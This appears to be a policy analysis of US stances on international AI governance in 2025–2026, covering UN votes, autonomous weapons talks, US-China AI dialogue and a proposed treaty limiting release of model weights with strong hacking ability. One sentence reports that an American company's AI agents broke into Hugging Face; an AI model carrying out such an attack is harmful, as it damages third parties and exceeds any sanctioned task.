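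EconoTimes reports that the draft confirms the United Nations as a convener of talks on civilian uses of AI in development and covers support for the panel and the dialogue. According to Kommersant, it has 13 points, including one that states must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations, and accused Western states of trying to block it. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

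Most countries that explained their votes against the draft did not object to international governance. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote proved the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it. Canada had called for a global oversight body two months before, so its vote can hardly have been a rejection of governance. It seems more likely that these countries distrusted the sponsor or wanted to protect bodies they had already agreed on.

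Some of the draft's supporters and abstainers also had doubts. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue.

In November the United States gave a narrower reason than it had in February, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches when it should have treated them equally. This objection was to the draft's contents, and a government willing to improve the text could make it too. Only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the panel's members in February, but 55 other countries joined them in November.

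The United States also often votes against texts in this committee, which makes any single vote less informative. At the same meeting it was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on trade and one of three to oppose a resolution on sand and dust storms, which it rejected because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States had voted against several other development texts the day before. It also opposed such texts under President Biden. The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality* records that in late 2024 the United States and Israel were the only countries to oppose the committee's trade resolution. The February vote and the speeches are therefore better evidence of future US policy on an AI treaty than this vote is.

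### Autonomous weapons

The United States objects directly to legal obligations in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments hold these talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

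Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that he wanted a legally binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. That month, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026), the United States opposed binding rules and wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines instead. Russia, meanwhile, was stalling the talks.

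This dispute differs from the one over the panel and the dialogue. Here the United States is willing to keep negotiating in a multilateral forum, and has offered its own text, as long as the result is not legally binding. The rules would also apply to its own armed forces, whereas the proposals in New York were mostly about companies and civilian systems. The Biden administration also preferred voluntary rules. Its diplomats proposed a non-binding code of conduct at the Geneva talks in 2021, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

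This is the best evidence among US positions at the United Nations of a lasting reluctance to accept binding rules on AI, because two administrations with very different views of the organisation have held it. It applies less directly to model weights. Governments are reluctant to limit their own weapons when they cannot check whether an enemy has done the same, and a drone that needs a human's approval can look identical from the outside to one that does not. Publishing a model's weights is visible to everyone, so other governments could see at once that a company had broken a ban on it, though secret transfers would be much harder to detect.

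## International AI agreements the United States has accepted since 2025

While it opposed the UN bodies and binding rules on autonomous weapons, the Trump administration accepted several international texts on AI. It endorsed a summit declaration in New Delhi, founded a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica, and agreed with China to discuss AI risks and report incidents. US officials use "global governance" for anything from a treaty to a discussion meeting, so the terms they accepted are a better guide to what they find acceptable.

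### The New Delhi declaration

The United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026 as the successor to the Paris meeting. Kratsios had told the summit on 20 February that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and according to reports before the close, it was expected to stay out of the declaration, as it had in Paris. India delayed the text by a day to collect more endorsements. The list it published on 21 February had 86 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and two international organisations.

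The declaration is a mild political commitment. It covers access to AI, skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and trustworthy systems, and most of its projects are voluntary platforms for sharing tools and experience. It favours voluntary, industry-led security measures. It assigns nobody to check what endorsers do, and a government could endorse it without changing any domestic rules.

Much of this resembles the Paris declaration, which is also about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries and also mentions energy. The United States therefore cannot object to those subjects as such, and must have rejected the Paris declaration for another reason. It also had a reason to please India, the host, which joined Pax Silica during the summit. Rejecting a declaration with no obligations would have publicly snubbed a new member.

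Kratsios's speech and the endorsement came a day apart, so he must have meant something more by "global governance" than governments agreeing on a text, even one with almost ninety endorsers. The United States had accepted another broad text a few months earlier, when the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), including China, adopted a non-binding AI initiative in South Korea.

### Pax Silica and the technology deals

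The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its founding declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. The signatories said they would reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, invest together, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration clearly refers to China without naming it.

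The Pax Silica declaration is also a political commitment. Each government decides which investments to screen and which exports to block, and the declaration created no inspectors or tribunal. But it does call for members to restrict investments and exports. Vance had told the Paris summit that the United States would work with allies to keep AI and chips away from adversaries, and Pax Silica gives them an organisation for doing so. The United States is evidently willing to coordinate restrictions on technology when they fall on its rivals.

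In June 2026 the partnership added a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Vance had contrasted "opportunity" with "safety" in Paris. The State Department has also expressed interest in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", which could include fraud, cyberattacks or stolen models. If the phrase means harm that has already happened, it is a poor basis for a limit on weight release, which would have to take effect before anyone misused the model.

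The United States has also made bilateral deals. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding called the Technology Prosperity Deal. Among other things, it committed the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work together on measuring and understanding advanced models. Similar deals with Japan and South Korea followed in October. By December the United States had suspended work on the British deal because of unrelated trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital services. The suspension breached no legal obligation, which is part of the appeal of non-binding deals to a government that wants to keep its freedom of action.

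### The dialogue and incident channel with China

The agreement with China is the most surprising, because the administration's AI policy is largely about staying ahead of China. It began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The proposal left out US export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

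China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said they took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials have therefore been in charge on both sides. By contrast, at the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Biden administration sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this a mismatch.

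The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version the next day as one of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both accounts describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but they differ in three details.

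- **The name.** The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's own announcement does not use it.
- **The status of the dialogue.** According to the American wording, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the Chinese, the two countries "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese wording they agree on its establishment. Both sides treat the incident channel as something still to be set up.
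- **The date.** The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026".

These differences between the summaries matter more because neither government has published a fuller agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on the last day of the visit that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet came out a few hours later and does not really contradict them. By the State Department's criteria, an exchange of views and a promise to set up a channel are probably too vague to be a binding agreement, and nothing public suggests that either side meant to be legally bound. No third party checks whether the two governments do what they promised.

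Both announcements also omit details that an operator of the channel would need. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each government should be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition of a qualifying incident matters. An American company's agents attacked another American company, so Washington might reasonably have regarded it as a domestic matter, while Beijing might have wanted to know whether the same agents could reach Chinese networks. The US government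 would also depend on the company to tell it what had happened.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline memorandum was much more precise, with an annex that specified the equipment and the route of the cable. Leaders could also send whatever they chose over the hotline, so nobody had to define an incident in advance. An AI channel could work the same way, but it would then oblige neither side to report anything.

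### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November, before Trump's trip to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi there would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier told an American broadcaster that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and communication, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

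Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, but it is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. Bessent did not mention a session either when he listed the trip's AI results the next day, in an interview carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The public evidence shows only that the two presidents discussed AI in the promised month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even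 as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent did report an agreement on military AI. He said the two presidents agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the second version would allow a drone to choose its own target during an operation that a general had approved. Xinhua's report includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about a military agreement. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. The two governments have not both announced the agreement Bessent described, so for now it is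 one official's account of a conversation.

The oral agreement is still evidence of US preferences. In the same month, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The administration was apparently willing to accept a principle about human control from one rival, orally and without verification, but not as law from a large group of states.

The United States kept competing with China before and after the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no contradiction between this and the talks, since a country can warn a competitor about an accident without helping it catch up. A shared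 limit on weight release would be harder to separate from the competition, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Brookings listed the approach to open-source models among the questions the dialogue had not settled.

### Trump's remarks at APEC

On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders' plenary that he opposed regulation of AI, but reports differ on whether he said "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on White House press pool notes, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle SI". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence, as does Kommersant, citing CBS News.

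Trump more likely said "globalist" than "robust." The two words sound alike in a noisy hall, and he had attacked a "globalist scheme" to control AI at the United Nations two months before. If he meant globalist regulation, he was objecting to rules from abroad and could in principle accept a strict American rule that matched a Chinese one, whereas an objection to robust regulation would cover strict rules from anyone, including Congress. The rest of the sentence, about anything that would control or stifle the technology, suggests that he would dislike both kinds of regulation.

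He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements, which governments had to manage very carefully. IANS noted that he announced no new order, bill or repeal in the reported remarks. The remarks and the meeting later that day fairly reflect the administration's position, which is that it will talk to other governments about the dangers but does not want the talks to slow American companies down. Trump had expressed much the same position in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

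### The proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

Trump himself made one proposal that does not fit this pattern easily. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the United Nations could play a constructive role.

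The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding agreement in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Almost every country belongs to it, but it has no inspectors. Verification is difficult because a laboratory can use the same fermenters and microbes for a vaccine or a weapon, and because companies fear that inspectors will take their trade secrets. AI might help by searching satellite images, purchase records, scientific papers and genetic sequences for patterns that human analysts would miss. Trump did not explain which of these uses he had in mind, who would run the system, or what would happen when it flagged a possible violation.

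On its face, Trump's proposal was an offer to build a multilateral system, with UN involvement, to verify compliance with a binding treaty. That went much further than the UN Scientific Panel, which the United States voted against five months later. But the proposal would use AI for inspections without regulating it. The treaty would still restrict pathogens and weapons, and American AI companies would gain a customer. A government can consistently support that and reject every proposal to regulate AI. The system would have to examine American laboratories for "everyone" to trust it, and it is less clear whether Washington would allow that.

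There is little sign that this has happened. A working group of the convention's members, which had been discussing verification and other subjects since 2023, ended 2025 without agreeing on a package of measures. A system of this kind would need Chinese participation, but the eight points that China published after Xi's visit in September 2026 do not include biological weapons. That same week, Amodei was still asking the Security Council for a narrow ban on using AI to develop such weapons. The proposal is some evidence that Trump does not object to verification in principle, but without a text or a budget, it is weak evidence of what he would accept in practice.

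### What the accepted texts have in common

The number of parties does not seem to determine whether the United States accepts an agreement. It prefers small groups that it has chosen, as with Pax Silica, but it also joined 85 other countries in New Delhi. None of its agreements appears to be legally binding. None gives a standing body authority over members or limits which models a company may train or publish. They provide for talks, shared methods, investment and warnings. Where they restrict technology, as Pax Silica does, each government applies the restriction itself and directs it at outsiders.

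These features describe the agreements the United States has accepted, but they are a weaker guide to what it will accept. The Paris Call of November 2026 had all of them, and the United States stayed out. The UN Scientific Panel also has no authority, yet the United States voted against appointing its members. Other factors must have mattered in those cases, perhaps who convened the group or what supporters hoped it would lead to. The administration seems more comfortable with a forum that it leads or can leave than with one that might gain powers over time.

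A treaty restricting the release of model weights would not need a standing authority, since each government could license or forbid publication by its own companies. It could also start with few parties. But it would be legally binding and would limit what American developers may publish. The closest thing to a precedent is Pax Silica's commitment to keep sensitive technology from rivals, which is relevant because anyone in a rival country can download published weights. The administration has so far applied that reasoning to chips and stolen models, but not to models that American companies choose to publish.

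## The US arguments against international AI rules, and the replies

US officials have defended these choices with four arguments, about sovereignty, competition with China, the growth of a young industry, and the faults of international forums. Kratsios (2026) made all but the competition argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Officials rarely spell out the steps in these arguments. Filling in the missing steps makes each argument stronger and makes it easier to see which step a critic has to reject. Officials did not aim any of the four specifically at a limit on releasing model weights, so an argument may be right about a UN regulator but weak against such a limit.

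### Sovereignty

Trump and Kratsios both hold that international bodies would take control of American AI policy. In full, the argument runs:

1. A country's AI rules should come from a government that answers to its own people.
2. An international body that governed AI would make some of those rules for Americans, who could not vote its officials out.
3. Such bodies tend to gain powers over time, so joining even a weak one is a step towards that outcome.
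4. The United States should therefore stay out of them.

The argument has defenders outside government. *Kratsios On AI*, the Lexington Institute's summary of an article by Paul Steidler, praised Kratsios for telling the Security Council in 2025 that there was "no way" the United Nations would dictate US policy.

Kratsios argues that AI governance must be local because it deals with "the particular needs and interests of particular people". This is persuasive for AI in schools, courts and hospitals, where countries want different things and mostly bear the results themselves, but less persuasive for harm that crosses borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complained that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help, or from a cyberthreat that copies itself and adapts. A defender could reply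 that national policy can also provide vaccines and software repairs. But no American law can stop a company in Hangzhou or Paris from publishing a model, and Washington would need some kind of agreement, or pressure, to do that.

The administration is also willing to apply pressure. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* said that allies should follow US export controls, and that if they supplied the restricted goods themselves, the US should respond with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. CSIS notes that a US executive order of the same month aimed at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and "governance models". Officials can reply that other countries don't have to buy American chips, but the European Union can argue just as fairly that American companies don't have to sell to Europeans,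 and Vance did not accept that argument.

The usual reply to the fear of foreign rule-makers is that a treaty would bind the United States only if it consented. It could also insist on a right to withdraw, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, and its veto protects it in the Security Council. This is a good reply, though one president's consent commits later presidents until one of them withdraws, and withdrawal can provoke other countries. Leaving a treaty on model weights would be unusually easy, because an American company could publish its model on the day the withdrawal took effect. Chinese companies could do the same if China withdrew, so an exit clause that protects American sovereignty also makes the treaty less dependable for Americans.

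Refusing treaties does not exempt American companies from foreign rules either. The European laws that Vance criticized apply to them without US consent. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* pointed out that global companies will face different rules and compliance costs while Washington stays out of the talks. American negotiators might reduce those costs by taking part.

The strongest part of the argument is the worry that weak bodies gain powers. Guterres has said he wants governments to build on the UN panel and dialogue. In a treaty, the risk depends on the amendment clause. Most treaties bind a party only to the amendments it accepts, but there are exceptions. The United States belongs to one, the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered,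 and the change binds every party. A limit on weight release would need frequent revision as models and defences improved. A US negotiator would have good reason to demand a carefully drafted clause that required American consent for any revision, but the risk is a poor reason to refuse the treaty.

### Competition with China

Trump relies most on the argument from competition. In September 2026, as PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported, he said he did not want to cede the American edge to China, while accepting that AI needed some regulation, which he did not describe. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* approvingly presented beating China as the administration's top priority, and freedom to innovate and invest as the way to do it. The argument needs four premises:

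1. The leader in AI will gain large economic and military advantages, so an American lead over China protects Americans.
2. A limit on AI slows down the countries that keep to it.
3. China would break the limit, and the United States might find out too late.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

From these it follows that the United States should not accept limits, even ones that China has also accepted.

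Few people in Washington dispute that the lead is valuable, but it is short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. So anyone could download a model that hacked about as well as a leading American system released four months earlier. That lead gives defenders time to repair some software before the same abilities become available to everyone. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that the dangers of American frontier models are likely a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

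A pause in training would slow those who observed it, but a limit on publishing model weights would leave companies free to train models, sell access to them and supply them to the US armed forces. It would also stop rivals from downloading the models. It would still hurt a country's competitive position, because countries also compete for the developers and businesses that build on open models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. Both are good reasons for the United States not to adopt a limit alone. A limit that bound both countries would probably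 hurt Chinese companies more, since they publish their best models and the leading American developers mostly do not.

The hardest question to settle is whether falling behind would do more harm than the rules would prevent, because both harms are speculative. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the industry's fears were overblown. If they are right, almost any limit would do more harm than good. But Nonzero argues that the race is itself dangerous, because as it nears its end, the country in second place has a growing incentive to cripple the leader's AI programme, even by force. An American lead would not remove that danger and could increase it.

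The administration has not treated every risk as a hoax, however. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos model over fears that it would aid cyberattacks, then two weeks later let the company supply it to some "trusted" US firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Mythos was a closed model, which Anthropic could monitor and withdraw. Having held it back because of its hacking ability, the government can hardly argue that the same ability in a model with published weights is too speculative to act on.

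The remaining fear is that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The general reply is that a country should accept only reciprocal limits that it can verify. A ban on publishing model weights meets that standard because any breach would be public. Secretly giving weights to the Chinese army would not breach the ban, since nothing would be published. The more serious danger is that China would openly break the ban. The United States could then lift the limit on its own companies, but it could not recall the weights.

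### Beijing's support for oversight and its own open models

Reciprocity also requires China to accept the limit. Chinese diplomats support global governance of AI at nearly every UN meeting, but we can't infer from this whether Beijing would stop its own companies from publishing their best models.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not decided whether to do so. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that China would keep releasing open-weight models. Webster points out that the phrase about openness comes from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed, and that Xi went on to call for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials insist on both development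 and security, and have not yet said which takes priority when they conflict.

Webster also argues that the Chinese government could stop a release, by law or by other means. Since DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out, it evidently did not regard them as an unacceptable risk. It also had reasons to allow them, because open models have put Chinese technology into use around the world and brought Chinese start-ups investment and talent. Open models also undercut American companies' prices, and they spare Chinese developers from having to serve every user themselves, which they lack the chips to do.

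A threat to China might change Beijing's mind. Webster doubts that officials are very afraid of dissidents using open models, because they already watch domestic networks so closely, but thinks that hacking against Chinese interests could persuade them to change course. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning in July that a regulatory shift might be imminent.

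China's policy on open models shows signs of shifting. That month, Chinese authorities discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) described Beijing as considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. By October there was a formal proposal for export controls. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

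These measures would have some of the same effects as a limit on weight release, but they serve a different purpose. Export controls keep valuable technology from foreigners, and the government that imposes them can lift them at any time. A treaty would require China to promise other countries that it would not lift its controls, and China has little record of making binding promises. Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States joined when more than twenty countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures in September 2026. The two have come closest to a common position on open models in an APEC statement from Chengdu in July. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that they and nineteen other economies backed open-source models built with "strong security assurance", a phrase that could mean anything from a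 checklist to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models.

Beijing would probably also question whether the limit was fair. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes Chinese officials as championing open AI in public while privately fearing a closed American model they cannot use. A ban on publishing models with strong hacking abilities would leave Mythos in American hands while stopping Chinese companies from competing by publishing their own. China might well want something in return, such as looser chip controls or a limit on the use of closed models too. Its support for oversight makes an agreement conceivable, but does not show that it would accept one on American terms.

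### Growth and incumbents

In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated Vance's complaints about early regulation and large companies, saying that policy centred on "speculative risks" holds back competition, "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Their case is:

1. AI is a young technology, and nobody yet knows its best uses or its real dangers.
2. Rules that governments write now will therefore forbid useful things and miss some of the harmful ones.
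3. The cost of complying falls hardest on small firms and poor countries, so the rules protect the companies that already lead.
4. Governments find it harder to correct a mistake in a treaty than one in their own law.
5. They should therefore wait, and regulate particular uses of AI under existing national laws.

US officials have said little about how hard treaties are to correct, but they need an argument like this to explain why international rules are worse than national ones.

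The AI industry is young but already large. Kratsios told the same audience that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that a billion people were using the leading American platforms. An industry of that size can afford some testing. Still, nobody can predict how AI will develop, which is a reason to write narrow rules and review them often.

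Kratsios illustrated the danger of early rules with nuclear power, which he said had been "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades because of fear. The example supports his case, since heavy regulation did raise the cost of reactors. But accidents, particularly at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, also did much to turn the public against nuclear power, so too little safety can hold back an industry as well as too much. Kratsios partly accepts this. He named lack of trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, and said that policies to protect the public, including regulation, were necessary to earn that trust. He disagrees with the critics about which rules to have and who should write them. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, is harsher on the administration, describing it and its allies as lonely in insisting that development must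 accelerate without ground rules from governments.

The claim that regulation favors large firms is right for most safety rules. An audit costs about the same for a company with fifty employees as for one with fifty thousand, and the smaller company has less money to pay for it. A limit on weight release would in one way be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do almost nothing to comply, because they already keep their best weights private. The burden would fall on companies that compete by publishing their weights, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, and on the start-ups and universities that build on their models. Businesses that now run a free model on their own computers would have to buy access to a closed one to get the strongest abilities.

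So a release limit could protect closed developers, and those developers have been asking for rules. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety measures (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). That is a good reason for governments to set the threshold themselves, but it does not show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

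Governments could reduce the damage by letting the developer of a restricted model sell access to it, as closed companies do, and by putting duties such as outside testing and theft protection on closed developers too. They could also allow a model to be published once defenders had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The damage would be harder to avoid in developing countries. Kratsios offered them "sovereign AI", partly through American open-source models that they could adapt to their own languages and run on their own equipment. For models above the limit, those countries would depend on a foreign company's permission, which he told them to avoid.

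### The choice of forum

The administration set out its case against international forums in the Action Plan of July 2025, in a section on countering Chinese influence. Its complaint about "burdensome regulations" covered the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which manages internet addresses. It also objected to vague codes of conduct, and to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The argument is shorter than the others:

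1. International forums tend to produce burdensome or ideological rules for AI.
2. China has a growing influence over what they produce.
3. Rules from these forums would therefore damage American companies and values.
4. The United States should not accept them.

The complaint about burdensome rules is weaker than it sounds, because none of the listed bodies can regulate an American AI company. The European Union can, but it is not on the list. The administration has a better case that some of the listed bodies' texts are vague. China's influence also varies widely among these bodies. China is a member of the G20 and active in the telecommunication union, but it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. CSIS notes that Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

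A stronger case against the United Nations comes from outside the administration. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay written before Trump returned to office, Nabil opposed a single UN agency for AI. Nabil disputed the comparison that supporters often make with the agency that inspects nuclear plants, because governments broadly agree on what nuclear proliferation is and why it is bad, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. Nuclear energy also depends on reactors and special materials that inspectors can find, whereas data, algorithms and expertise spread easily among private companies. Nabil also argued that autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and unequal development pose dangers too different for one organisation to handle, especially one whose members have such different values.

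Nabil wanted the United Nations to work on narrower problems where it had an advantage, mostly through voluntary frameworks, and did not conclude that there should be no international rules. He also suggested that a few technologically advanced countries might do better at joint research. The same idea is the natural reply to the argument about forums, since the United States can negotiate somewhere else if the United Nations is too large, too slow or too open to Chinese influence.

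The Action Plan supports that reply. In it the administration backed "like-minded nations working together" on AI, and told the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in international bodies to argue for approaches it liked. It also proposed "plurilateral controls", agreed among a limited group of countries, so that the United States would not have to rely only on multilateral treaty bodies. It went further on biology. It wanted research institutions with federal funding to use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers, and called it "essential" to work with allies to get other countries to adopt such measures. The plan therefore does not reject international rules entirely. Kratsios has since used much broader language, and the argument about forums does not justify the difference.

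Defenders of the US position have one good answer, which is that China prefers the United Nations and a small group of American allies could not limit the release of Chinese models. But the US and China have already agreed to talk to each other about AI, so a UN process is not their only option.

### A narrow agreement on hacking ability

Suppose the United States, China, Britain and France agreed not to let their companies publish the weights of any model above a set level of hacking ability. Each government would apply the rule to its own developers. The agreement would create no agency and would not restrict training, private use or the sale of access. All four governments would have to agree to any change in the threshold.

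Governments can already measure models' hacking ability fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and tests whether they can plan and carry out a long attack alone in simulated networks called cyber ranges. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese model that was available to users from 16 July and whose weights were due for release by 27 July. The two governments were therefore able to test a foreign model together quickly. But AISI planned to repeat its fuller tests on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot, the developer, had published the weights, which would be too late to enforce a limit on their release. Companies would have to give testers access earlier.

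The US objection to forums does not apply to an agreement like this, because it would involve no UN process and China would have influence only as one of four parties that all had to agree.

The sovereignty argument is much weaker against a treaty under which the US government would write and enforce its own rule, and no foreign official could forbid a release in the United States. Part of the argument still holds, because the United States would not be free to change its policy unless it withdrew. But states give up that kind of freedom in every treaty, and the Trump administration would have to explain why this one was worse than a trade agreement.

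Most of the competition argument also fails, because the limit would not slow training and so would not force the United States to choose between safety and its lead. Secret cheating would matter less than in most arms agreements. The remaining risks are that China would openly publish a dangerous model, or leave the agreement to do so, and that a company in a fifth country would publish one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since, as Webster notes, the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Controls on chips would be a partial remedy, because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

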